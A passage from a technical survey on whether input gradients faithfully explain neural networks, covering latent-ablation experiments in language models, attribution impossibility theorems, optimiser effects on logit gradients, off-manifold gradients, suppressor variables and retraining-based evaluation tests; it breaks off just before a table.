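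They randomly assigned 7,063 of the 8,828 prompts to selecting latents. After removing ten duplicates from the rest, they used the remaining 1,755 to compute gradients and intervene. They grouped these evaluation prompts by task, answer and length, and the main analyses used groups of at least three prompts. Without the grouping, a regression would mostly have compared prompts with different answers.

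For each ablation, the gradient prediction was the dot product of the change in activations with the gradient at that prompt. The competing prediction came from a linear probe, a regression of the output on the component of the final token's activation along the latent's direction. The probe's predicted effect was its slope times the change in that component.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient (%) | Correct sign, probe (%) | Mean absolute error, gradient | Mean absolute error, probe |
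|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The signs cover only ablations that had some effect, and the errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

The probe predicted the right sign less than half the time, mostly because the scoring counted a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. The probe read only the final token, where many of the latents were never active, and in those cases it predicted no change. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, and these almost always predicted some change. Their signs still disagreed with the gradient's in 16 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. The gradient's advantage is therefore real, but the sign percentages exaggerate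 it.

For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance method based on observed activations ranked one latent first among 39 candidates, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted a change of 0.224 standard deviations for this second ablation, and the actual change was 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates them but adds no further evidence.

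Gradients also helped to choose latents. The team used training prompts to select sets of up to ten latents per task, then ablated them on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28, but their average advantage over that method was statistically uncertain.

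### What observed activations cannot determine

The same paper proves that nobody could, in general, work out these gradients from activations and outputs alone. Suppose a researcher has recorded the activation x and the output F(x) for a set of prompts. Let V contain every direction that is a combination of differences between recorded activations. Choose any vector ζ at right angles to V and any recorded activation x₁, and define

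F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

For every recorded x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. F and F_ζ therefore produce the same records, and every correlation, probe or statistical test gives the same result for both. But the gradient of F_ζ is ∇F + ζ everywhere.

If an intervention changes the activation by ū on average, both its predicted effect and the effect of actually carrying out the edit differ by ū·ζ under F_ζ. Whenever ū has a part outside V, ζ can be chosen to give any effect, positive or negative. This is Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues, and it holds for any class of functions that still contains F after terms like this one are added to F.

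For example, suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (2, 0) and outputs 0 and 2. The output might equal the first coordinate, or the first coordinate plus seven times the second. Adding 1 to the second coordinate leaves the output unchanged in the first case and raises it by 7 in the second.

Guo and colleagues say the proposition extends the off-manifold argument by Anders and colleagues from a classifier's inputs to interventions on activations. It covers averages over prompts and edits that vary from prompt to prompt. It is narrower in another respect, because V is flat. If the data lie on a circle, V is the whole plane, so the proposition leaves nothing free to vary, whereas the extension theorem still allows the outward slope to vary.

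In the experiments, the median steering edit lay more than 99.9 percent outside V. This is partly because no group had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. The figure cannot be used to estimate how many dimensions the activations of all possible prompts would fill.

Gradients could predict more than 90 percent of the signs, even though the data leave gradients undetermined, because Guo and colleagues had the network itself. The proposition concerns someone who has only the records and must consider every function that fits them. Guo and colleagues could differentiate the one function the network computes, and their ablations ran that same network on edited activations. If training had produced F_ζ instead of F, the gradient of F_ζ would have predicted the effects of ablations on F_ζ just as well.

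The ablation results are therefore good evidence that gradients describe the network accurately. They aren't evidence against the view that gradients mostly reflect behaviour that the training data didn't determine. An ablation can move an activation away from the values it takes on the data, and the effect can then be as arbitrary as the gradient that predicts it.

### How far the approximation extends

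In their steering experiments, Guo and colleagues started with steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. The median ratio of the measured response to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001. Calculus guarantees agreement for a small enough step, so this result mainly shows the steps were small enough.

The gradient's predictions become less accurate as the step grows. When the step was as large as the latent's strongest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 percent of the latents selected by the importance method, depending on the model. At five times that step, the figure was 65 to 74 percent. Researchers therefore need to run a large intervention to know its effect, although gradients can help them decide which interventions to try first.

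### Attributions that add up

Many users prefer attributions that sum to something meaningful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus its average over some baseline.
- Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

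Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

A function of one feature illustrates the main argument. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus f at the baseline. Suppose x is 1, the baseline is 0, f(1) is 5 and f rises steeply near 1. The attribution is 0 if f(0) is 5, and −3 if f(0) is 8. Bending f between 0 and 1 can produce either value without changing f near 1.

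Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in general for classes of models rich enough to include such bends. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough. For any behaviour along one feature near x, and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its attribution. So no rule for interpreting the attribution can reliably determine whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. In the worst case, any such rule's detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than guessing.

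The theorem shows that meeting its two requirements doesn't make an attribution informative about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which isn't quite right, because Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages, because a worst case might never arise in practice. They used functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, they compared the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope. The signs differed between a quarter and half of the time.

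The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. The entries of the warm logit's gradient, (3, 1), sum to 4, but completeness would require a sum of 8, the amount the logit rises between (0, 0) and (2, 2). Bilodeau and colleagues state that for a small enough change, a gradient always distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that barely does, while methods that are both complete and linear can still fail.

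How small the change must be depends on the network, and the proposition needs an unstated assumption about curvature. A tiny, rapid ripple like the earlier sine wave can have zero slope at x and still change the output nearby. Suppose the curvature is at most L, and the user wants to distinguish changes larger than εδ from changes of at most half that size, within a distance δ. Curvature can alter the average slope over that distance by at most Lδ/2, which is at most ε/4 if δ is no more than ε/(2L). Checking whether the gradient's size exceeds 3ε/4 then always distinguishes the two cases.

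Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues show that this guarantee may not extend to changes of practical size. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They tested whether one could tell from the attributions which direction raised the output and which features the output was unusually sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

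This differs sharply from the 91 to 97 percent in the language-model experiments. The results don't contradict each other, because one study edited single pixels and the other edited learned directions. Together, they show that the accuracy of a gradient for finite changes has to be measured separately for each kind of network and edit.

For cases where the gradient fails to measure sensitivity, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model many times. They calculate that, for models whose output can't change faster than their input, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features considered together, whereas computing a gradient takes one backward pass.

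### What the axioms imply for gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, showed that common axioms leave little choice of attribution when a model is nearly linear. They assume that attributions satisfy completeness with a fixed baseline x′, that a feature which never affects the output gets no credit, and that the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

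The argument starts with a model that depends on one feature. Every other feature gets nothing, so by completeness this feature gets the whole difference between the outputs at x and x′. A linear model is a sum of such models, so feature j must get wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). For a smooth model, the first-order Taylor expansion at x supplies the linear part:

attributionⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ × (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) + remainderⱼ

This is gradient times input, measured from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how the method treats curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that, if we also assume similar models get similar attributions, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the model's largest curvature. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, that limit is useful only if the curvature is very small.

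For the curved model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, but the attributions should sum to 1 if the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, which equals gradient times input plus a remainder of −½. Gradient times input therefore breaks the axioms for this model, although it is the only method that satisfies them for linear models with a baseline of zero.

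These results fit with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose counterexamples rely on sharp bends between the input and the baseline. A nearly linear model has no such bends, so one can recover the slope by dividing a complete attribution by xⱼ − x′ⱼ. The attribution's sign alone can still mislead. For example, if f(x) = 3x, the input is −1 and the baseline is 0, the attribution is −3, although raising x raises the output.

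None of these axioms refers to the data. A feature counts as irrelevant only if it has no effect at any input, including inputs that never occur. The altered loan model's tax field fails this test, so the axioms allow it a large attribution, even though tax and income cancel for every applicant.

### Responses to edits and reasons for predictions

An exact description of how a network responds to changes in its input can still fail to explain a prediction. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. The gradient is zero for both features, and setting either one alone to zero leaves the output at 1. By these tests neither feature matters, yet setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature ½, which seems to explain this prediction better.

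Guo and colleagues caution that predicting the effect of an intervention doesn't show that a latent is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or that it is necessary or sufficient for it. In the altered loan model, the gradient correctly predicts that erasing a woman's recorded tax would get her loan approved. But her gender decided the outcome, because the contributions of her income and tax almost cancelled out.

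## Does ordinary training leave input gradients arbitrary?

People mostly use gradients to explain networks that nobody has manipulated. The training loss is the same for networks that differ only by a shared shift or by a change off the data manifold. But training starts from particular random weights, follows a particular rule and ends at one network. How arbitrary that network's gradients are depends on what the rule does in directions that don't affect the loss.

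### The shared shift under gradient descent

Let the last layer compute each logit as fᵢ = wᵢ·h, where h is the vector of final hidden activations and wᵢ is the weight vector for class i. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to fᵢ is pᵢ for a wrong class and pᵢ − 1 for the correct class. If three classes have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the derivatives are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. They always sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient for each weight vector is the same number times h, so the gradients for the weight vectors sum to zero too:

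Σᵢ ∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = (Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) h = 0

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of these gradients at each step, so it changes the individual weight vectors but never their sum, whatever the data or the learning rate. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only combines gradients from earlier steps.

Let w̄ be the mean of the class weight vectors. The mean logit is w̄·h, and each logit equals the mean logit plus a remainder. The remainder is an average of differences between logits, which the predictions determine, so a shared shift can affect only the mean logit. Plain gradient descent leaves w̄ at its random initial value.

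The mean logit's gradient changes during training, but only as a side effect of changes in h. Adding the same vector to every wᵢ doesn't alter the loss's gradient with respect to h, so no update to the earlier layers depends on w̄. The mean logit ends up as a random combination of trained features. Its gradient may show the outlines of objects if the features respond to outlines, even though training has given w̄ no information about the classes.

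This random part is usually small when there are many classes. If the initial weight vectors are independent and of similar length, their mean is about 1/√C times as long as each of them, where C is the number of classes. That is 71 percent for two classes, 32 percent for ten and 3 percent for a thousand.

Weight decay shrinks it further. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the contribution from the loss. The loss contributes nothing to the sum, so after T steps the sum is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its initial value. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived this as one of several conservation laws that follow from symmetries of the loss. When they trained VGG-16, an image classifier, for 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet photographs, the sums of the last layer's weights followed the predicted exponential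 curves almost perfectly. With very strong momentum the sums oscillated, as the theory also predicted.

Ordinary amounts of weight decay may not fully remove the initial sum. Kunin and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 images in batches of 256, for about 39,000 steps. At their learning rate of 0.1, the formula implies that 68 percent of the initial sum remains if the weight decay is 0.0001, and 2 percent if it is 0.001.

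These results weaken the case against single-logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a shared shift can change a logit's gradient arbitrarily. The log-sum-exp absorbs this shift and supplies most of the logit's gradient when a classifier is confident. But the log-sum-exp equals the mean logit plus a quantity that the predictions determine. If w̄ is close to zero, the logit's gradient is close to the average gradient of the differences between that logit and all the logits, which no shared shift can alter. A thousand-class image classifier trained by gradient descent with weight decay should come close to meeting this condition.

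### Adam and other exceptions

Developers normally train large language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its past size. On the first step, this reduces every gradient to its sign. The derivatives −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 then produce updates of equal size, one up and two down, so the sum of the weight vectors changes.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) uses this effect to explain why a language model's output embeddings, also called unembedding vectors, tend to cluster away from the origin. Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare tokens, whose past gradients are small, so the updates no longer cancel across the vocabulary. The proposed fix, Coupled Adam, restores the cancellation by averaging Adam's measure of past gradient size over all tokens.

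| Optimiser for the embeddings | Model size (parameters) | Length of the mean embedding ÷ average length of an embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 125–760 million | 0.63–0.82 |
| Adam | 1.3 and 2.6 billion | 0.40–0.45 |
| Coupled Adam | 125–760 million | 0.01–0.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 1.3 and 2.6 billion | 0.03–0.14 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 125 million | 0.01–0.02 |

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, independent random embeddings would give a ratio of about 0.004. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the drift that remains in the larger models trained with Coupled Adam. A model with tied weights uses the same vectors as input embeddings and to predict tokens, and the gradients from the input side don't sum to zero.

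A long mean embedding doesn't necessarily distort gradients. If its dot product with h is about the same for every input, it raises all logits by a constant, and a constant has no gradient. The ratios in the table show that Adam removes the protection gradient descent gives, but they don't measure how much of a logit's gradient comes from the shift.

Shifting every logit by the same amount can also change predictions in practice, because computers round numbers. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers this to 0.091. Subtracting 128 from every logit before rounding would avoid the error. They also trained small language models at seven learning rates and found that at the highest rates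 the mean logit and the loss both diverged, and that weight decay helped only a little.

Developers have several ways to prevent this, and each affects what a logit's gradient means:

- Centring makes the same correction as attribution graphs, subtracting the mean from every output embedding, but does so after each training step. Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed this method.
- Z-loss, which OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 use, adds a small penalty on the square of the log-sum-exp. If the penalty held the log-sum-exp at zero for every input, each logit would equal its log-probability, so its gradient would fade as the model became confident.
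- Soft-capping, which Gemma 2 uses, replaces each logit f with 30 tanh(f/30) before the softmax. Adding a constant to the uncapped logits then changes the predictions. Logits of 10 and 0 differ by 9.6 after capping, while logits of 40 and 30 differ by only 3.3.

The meaning of a single logit's gradient therefore varies between models with similar predictions, depending on a choice developers made for numerical stability. Gradients of logit differences are better for comparing two models.

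### Weights that the data never reach

Similar reasoning applies to off-manifold directions. For a linear score f = w·x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a number times the input x. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and any component of w at right angles to all of them keeps its initial value.

Suppose the two thermometers always agree and the initial weights are (0.7, −0.1). These weights are the sum of (0.3, 0.3), which is parallel to the data, and (0.4, −0.4), which is perpendicular to it. Training can change only the parallel part. If that part ends at (2, 2), the final weights are (2.4, 1.6). The first thermometer then looks 50 percent more important than the second, but a different random start could have reversed the order.

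Weight decay multiplies the frozen part by 1 − ηλ at every step. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, the frozen part takes about 14,000 steps to halve.

Adam can add an off-manifold part even when the weights start at zero. In the loan data, tax is always 0.4 times income, so every gradient for those two weights is a multiple of (1, 0.4). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so the off-manifold part of that step is 43 percent as long as the part along the data. This off-manifold part comes from the optimiser and the units of measurement, and retraining with another random seed wouldn't reveal it.

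Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the frozen-weight argument to a simple neural network with output Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0), summed over m hidden units. The inputs have d coordinates but lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Training changes the weight vectors wᵢ but keeps each uᵢ fixed at plus or minus 1/√m.

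The gradient for wᵢ is again a multiple of the input, so the off-manifold part of each wᵢ stays frozen. At an input x₀, the off-manifold part of the network's gradient is the sum of uᵢ times that frozen part over the k units active there. The trained parts of the weights alone determine which units are active, because the frozen parts have no effect on inputs in the subspace. The terms of the sum are therefore independent random vectors, and with standard initial weights the sum's length is typically about √(kℓ/md). Melamed and colleagues proved that it is at least √(kℓ/2md) with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

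For inputs with 784 coordinates that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, and with half of the units active, the frozen part of the gradient typically has length 0.69. This network's output equals the dot product of its gradient and its input, so an output of 10 at an input of length 28 requires a tangent part of length at least 0.36. The frozen part can therefore make up a large share of the gradient, although the tangent part can be much longer than this minimum.

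Starting from smaller weights reduces the frozen part in proportion, and weight decay again multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. An attacker moving off the subspace then had to change an image more to alter its predicted label, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected.

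The proof assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace and that only the first layer is trained. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real images don't lie exactly in a small subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95 percent of the variance, but the other 5 percent still produces some training gradient in the remaining directions. Training may act on those directions only slowly, as He and colleagues showed for noisy data.

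In convolutional networks, which are standard for images, each first-layer filter applies the same weights to every patch of the image. A patch might be 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Patches from real photographs vary in all 27 directions, so no part of the filter is frozen, even if whole images occupy a thin surface. The network can still have a large off-manifold gradient, but frozen first-layer weights wouldn't explain it.

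### What remains of the initial weights

Shah and colleagues tested whether randomness left over from the initial weights explains why gradients make poor attributions. They plotted the gradient at every pixel before and after ordinary training, on four image datasets. The values before and after training were uncorrelated, and the trained gradients were at least ten times larger. They concluded that the initial weights have little influence on the final gradients.

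Their test rules out an unchanged remnant of the initial gradient, but frozen weights can still affect the trained gradient because later layers' weights multiply them. Suppose a hidden unit has a frozen off-manifold weight of 0.1, and training changes its output weight from 0.5 to −5. The unit's contribution to the off-manifold gradient then changes from 0.05 to −0.5.

A more direct test is to retrain the same network from different initial weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the logit gradients of image classifiers "fluctuate considerably" between such runs. They also tested Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods. The amount of noise varied, but every method could still give qualitatively different attributions across runs.

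Woerl and colleagues found that averaging the maps over several networks removed the noisy artefacts. Images they generated with the gradients of 20 networks also showed more complete features than images generated with the gradients of one. Ordinary gradients therefore have a part that the data and architecture reproduce each time and a part that varies by chance. Some of this variation is meaningful, because two networks can rely on different cues and still be equally accurate. Some may also come from differences in the shared shift, since these were logit gradients.

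Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the stability of attributions under small changes to the input is also highly sensitive to how the network was optimised, which they say is rarely discussed in papers. Larger learning rates made gradient maps more stable with almost no extra computation, while penalising curvature directly took about four times as long. But a stable gradient can still be arbitrary. The thermometer classifier with weights (2.4, 1.6) has the same gradient at every input, so its maps are perfectly stable, but its greater weight on the first thermometer is still accidental.

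### Measuring gradients against a known manifold

Bordt and colleagues used MNIST32, a dataset of artificial digits they created, to measure how much of a gradient lies off the data manifold. They first trained a variational autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit to ten numbers and reconstruct it. They then drew random sets of ten numbers, turned them into images with the decoder, and used another network to label the images. For each image, differentiating the decoder's output with respect to each of the ten numbers gives ten vectors that span the manifold's tangent space at that image.

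A small decoder can't generate good photographs or medical scans from scratch, so for these they passed real images through an autoencoder and gave each reconstruction the original image's label. They then trained ordinary classifiers and measured how much of each logit gradient's length remained after projection onto the tangent space.

| Vector on MNIST32 | Share of length in the tangent space | Share of squared length |
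|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient of an ordinary network | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times input, ordinary network | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient of an adversarially trained network | 0.68 | 46% |

The squared shares are easier to interpret, because the squared lengths of the tangent and off-manifold parts add up to the squared length of the whole gradient. The ordinary gradient's tangent share of 0.31 means that about 90 percent of its squared length lies off the manifold, and that the off-manifold part is about three times as long as the tangent part. Even in the adversarially trained network, slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold.

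The ordinary gradient is still far from random. It is typically more than three times as large in a tangent direction as in an off-manifold direction, and the off-manifold part dominates only because there are 1,014 off-manifold directions and ten tangent directions. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, the tangent share fell for every method they tested.

On their version of CIFAR-10, the evidence of alignment is weaker. The gradients they showed to participants in a user study had an average tangent share of 0.27, compared with about 0.2 for a random vector. Squared, these shares are 7 percent and 5 percent. If logits were accurate log-densities, as the density hypothesis requires, the share at points on the manifold would be 1.

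Bordt and colleagues also tracked the share during training on MNIST32. It began at the random level, rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. If the off-manifold part had stayed the same while the tangent part grew, the share would have kept rising. So training must have enlarged the off-manifold part, unless the tangent part shrank, which seems unlikely given how much Shah and colleagues saw gradients grow.

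### Off the manifold but not arbitrary

Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy while its input gradient lies entirely in the tangent space for almost half of the data and entirely at right angles to it for almost all of the rest.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the data lie on the outline of a square, with x₁ running from −1 to 1 and a small gap around x₁ = 0, and the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. A classifier with the score x₁ labels every point correctly, and its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. This gradient is parallel to the outline along the top and bottom of the square and perpendicular to it on the left and right sides.

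The proof uses a similar closed path in any number of dimensions, with its corners smoothed. The classifier separates the classes by the widest margin possible among infinitely wide two-layer networks. Earlier theory connects this solution with ordinary gradient training. Bordt and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on such a problem to illustrate the result.

The theorem is presented as a warning that good generalisation doesn't align gradients with the manifold, but it also shows that an off-manifold gradient needn't be noise. On the right side of the square, by the existence theorem, another classifier could make the same predictions with any off-manifold gradient. Training still favours the score x₁, because it separates the whole dataset by the widest margin. The gradient of x₁ on that side correctly identifies the coordinate that determines the label, while its tangent projection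 is zero and would wrongly suggest that no coordinate matters.

Changes off the manifold can therefore replace at most the off-manifold share of a gradient, and this share overstates how much of the gradient is accidental. On MNIST32, 90 percent of the gradient's squared length can be manipulated. Some of that is left over from the initial weights or added by Adam, and some is a consistent result of fitting a curved dataset. Nobody can tell how much comes from each source using only a single network's tangent share.

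### Why a clear picture doesn't settle it

Bordt and colleagues asked 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, to compare pairs of maps. On MNIST32, the students judged the tangent part of an attribution to be more structured than the off-manifold part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never the reverse. When both maps were complete attributions for the same image, they preferred the one with the larger tangent share 315 times and the other 143 times. On CIFAR-10, they said gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and that the plain gradient did better in 36.

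Another possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that the students were partly recognising the picture itself. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, so it is zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the network does.

The MNIST32 results measure how structured a map looks, so we can learn little about the network from them. Even a random tangent vector looks structured, and randomizing all of the network's weights would not change how it looks.

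An attribution map can do well on a retraining test without depending on the model. Bordt and colleagues masked pixels by attributed importance, retrained a classifier on the masked images and compared accuracy. On MNIST32, ranking pixels by how closely they align with the tangent space did better than any attribution method, although that ranking used no information about the classifier. They point out that this ranking would fail on images containing objects that are irrelevant to the label.

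### A test for current models

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary gradients are far less arbitrary than the theorems allow. In image classifiers with many classes, gradient descent with weight decay should leave little arbitrary shared shift. The off-manifold part is a bigger problem, since it makes up most of the gradient where Bordt and colleagues could measure it exactly, and retraining changes saliency maps noticeably. But averaging over networks recovers a common pattern, so a good part of the gradient must be reproducible. It is hard to predict from small image classifiers how these amounts change in current large models, which are mostly trained with Adam.

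One open-weight language model would be enough to test whether the shared shift matters. A researcher could compute the gradient of a token's logit and the gradient of the same logit minus the mean logit, then measure the cosine similarity between them over many prompts. If it were close to 1, the shift would barely change the gradient's direction in that model, however long the model's mean embedding was.

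Measuring the rest takes several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. For image models, a researcher would compare the copies' gradients for the log-odds of the same class on the same held-out images. If each gradient is a common part plus independent noise, the average cosine similarity between copies estimates the common part's share of the squared length. With a similarity of 0.2, noise would make up 80 percent of a single gradient's squared length, but 17 percent for an average over 20 copies. Comparing the tangent and off-manifold parts separately would show where the copies disagree. Disagreement in the tangent part is a real difference in how the copies respond to realistic changes. Changing only the seed wouldn't reveal a bias that Adam gives every copy, so the researcher should also vary the optimiser.

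Language models need a different comparison because each copy learns its own embeddings, so the copies' gradients have no common coordinates. One could use each copy's gradient to predict the effect of replacing one word with another, then make the replacement and measure the effect. If the measured effects were the same across copies but the predicted effects differed, the differences between the gradients would be arbitrary results of training.

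## Do input gradients highlight the features a classifier uses?

A large entry in an input gradient could mark a feature that is informative about the label, one that the network relies on in general, or one that decided the present case. A feature need not be all three. For example, a burglar alarm relies on a sensor at every window, but when it rings, usually only one sensor set it off. A dog barking next door may be good evidence of a burglar, but the alarm doesn't respond to it.

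People who read saliency maps rarely say whether they mean the features a classifier relies on in general, the features that are informative, or the feature that decided a particular case. In experiments where we know how the classifier works, its input gradient mostly highlights the features it relies on in general. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to which features are informative, and often to which feature decided a particular case.

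### Features that cancel noise

Suppose a classifier has to recover a signal z, either 1 or −1. Its first input is the signal plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and its second input is the noise alone, x₂ = η. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. A classifier that receives only x₂ can do no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z, so the best linear classifier has the gradient (1, −1) and gives the two inputs weights of equal size.

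An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning that the classifier needs it even though it is independent of the label. For example, if z is 1 and the noise is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the score is 1, which is correct. Replacing x₂ with 0 changes the score to −2, which is wrong. Photographs can contain suppressors too. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) gives the example of background regions that capture the general lighting, which could help a network tell whether an object is pale or just brightly lit.

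The gradient can even rank a suppressor first. Wilming and colleagues also consider a version in which both inputs are noisy, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains the signal. The weights of the best classifier then have the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the gradient is proportional to (1, −1.6). The entry with the larger magnitude is for the input that is independent of the label.

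Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the classifier's output. In the original example the output is z, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This correctly identifies the informative input, but someone who read it as a list of the inputs the classifier needs might disconnect the second sensor. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The gradient is wrong by that definition, though it correctly shows which inputs the classifier relies on.

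Other methods also assign importance to x₂. Wilming and colleagues derived that its importance is non-zero under two methods that remove or shuffle a feature and measure how much performance drops. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem with many popular attribution methods on a linear benchmark.

This matters when someone audits a classifier for discrimination. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a high score for a protected attribute doesn't prove that the attribute counts for or against anyone. The classifier may be using it to remove unwanted variation from another input. For example, if a test systematically underestimates one group's ability, a classifier could use group membership to correct the test score. Its gradient would look the same as if it simply favoured the group.

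The example also shows the difference between the features a classifier relies on in general and those that decided a particular case. When the noise is 0, the inputs are (1, 0) and x₂ adds nothing to the score, but its gradient entry is still −1.

### The DiffROAR test

Shah and colleagues adapted an existing test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to check whether coordinates with larger gradients matter more. Researchers using ROAR remove the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrain the model, and count a large fall in accuracy as a success for the method. In earlier ROAR tests, gradient rankings had seemed no better than random ones.

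Shah and colleagues compared the two ends of the ranking directly. Their score, DiffROAR, is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy(top k%) − accuracy(bottom k%)

For the first accuracy, they kept the k percent of pixels with the largest absolute gradients in each image, set the rest to zero, then trained and tested a new network on the resulting images. For the second, they did the same but kept the k percent with the smallest absolute gradients. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful to the new network.

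| Images | Network | DiffROAR for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive whenever some pixels were missing |
| Fashion MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as a random ranking |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when k was below about 40 |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative when k was below about 40 |

Three other image classifiers had less extreme scores. With 20 percent of pixels kept, DenseNet121 scored roughly −5 points, Inception-v3 scored 2 and VGG11 scored 1. Adversarially trained versions scored about 15, so the test can give a clearly positive result.

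A shared shift can't explain the negative scores. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test with loss gradients, where any shared shift cancels out, the two ResNets still scored below zero for k under 30. The choice of zero as the replacement value didn't matter much either, since random noise gave the same results on CIFAR-10.

### Faults in retraining tests

Retraining tests measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while the attribution describes the old network. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identified two ways this mismatch distorts the results of ROAR.

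One problem is that ROAR can create a new clue when some attributions are negative. Suppose pictures of 1s and 7s both contain a vertical stroke. In a 1, the stroke is the main evidence, so it gets a high score and ROAR removes it. In a 7, it gets a negative score because it is better evidence for a 1, so ROAR leaves it. Between these two digits, any picture that still has the stroke must be a 7. A network retrained on these pictures can become very accurate by using this clue, even if the attributions were perfect.

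The other fault comes from redundancy. If several groups of pixels carry the same information, the original network may use only one group. After ROAR removes that group, the new network can learn from the others.

Cai and colleagues trained new networks on images with only 10 percent of their pixels. They ranked pixels by signed attribution, so "lowest" in this table means most negative:

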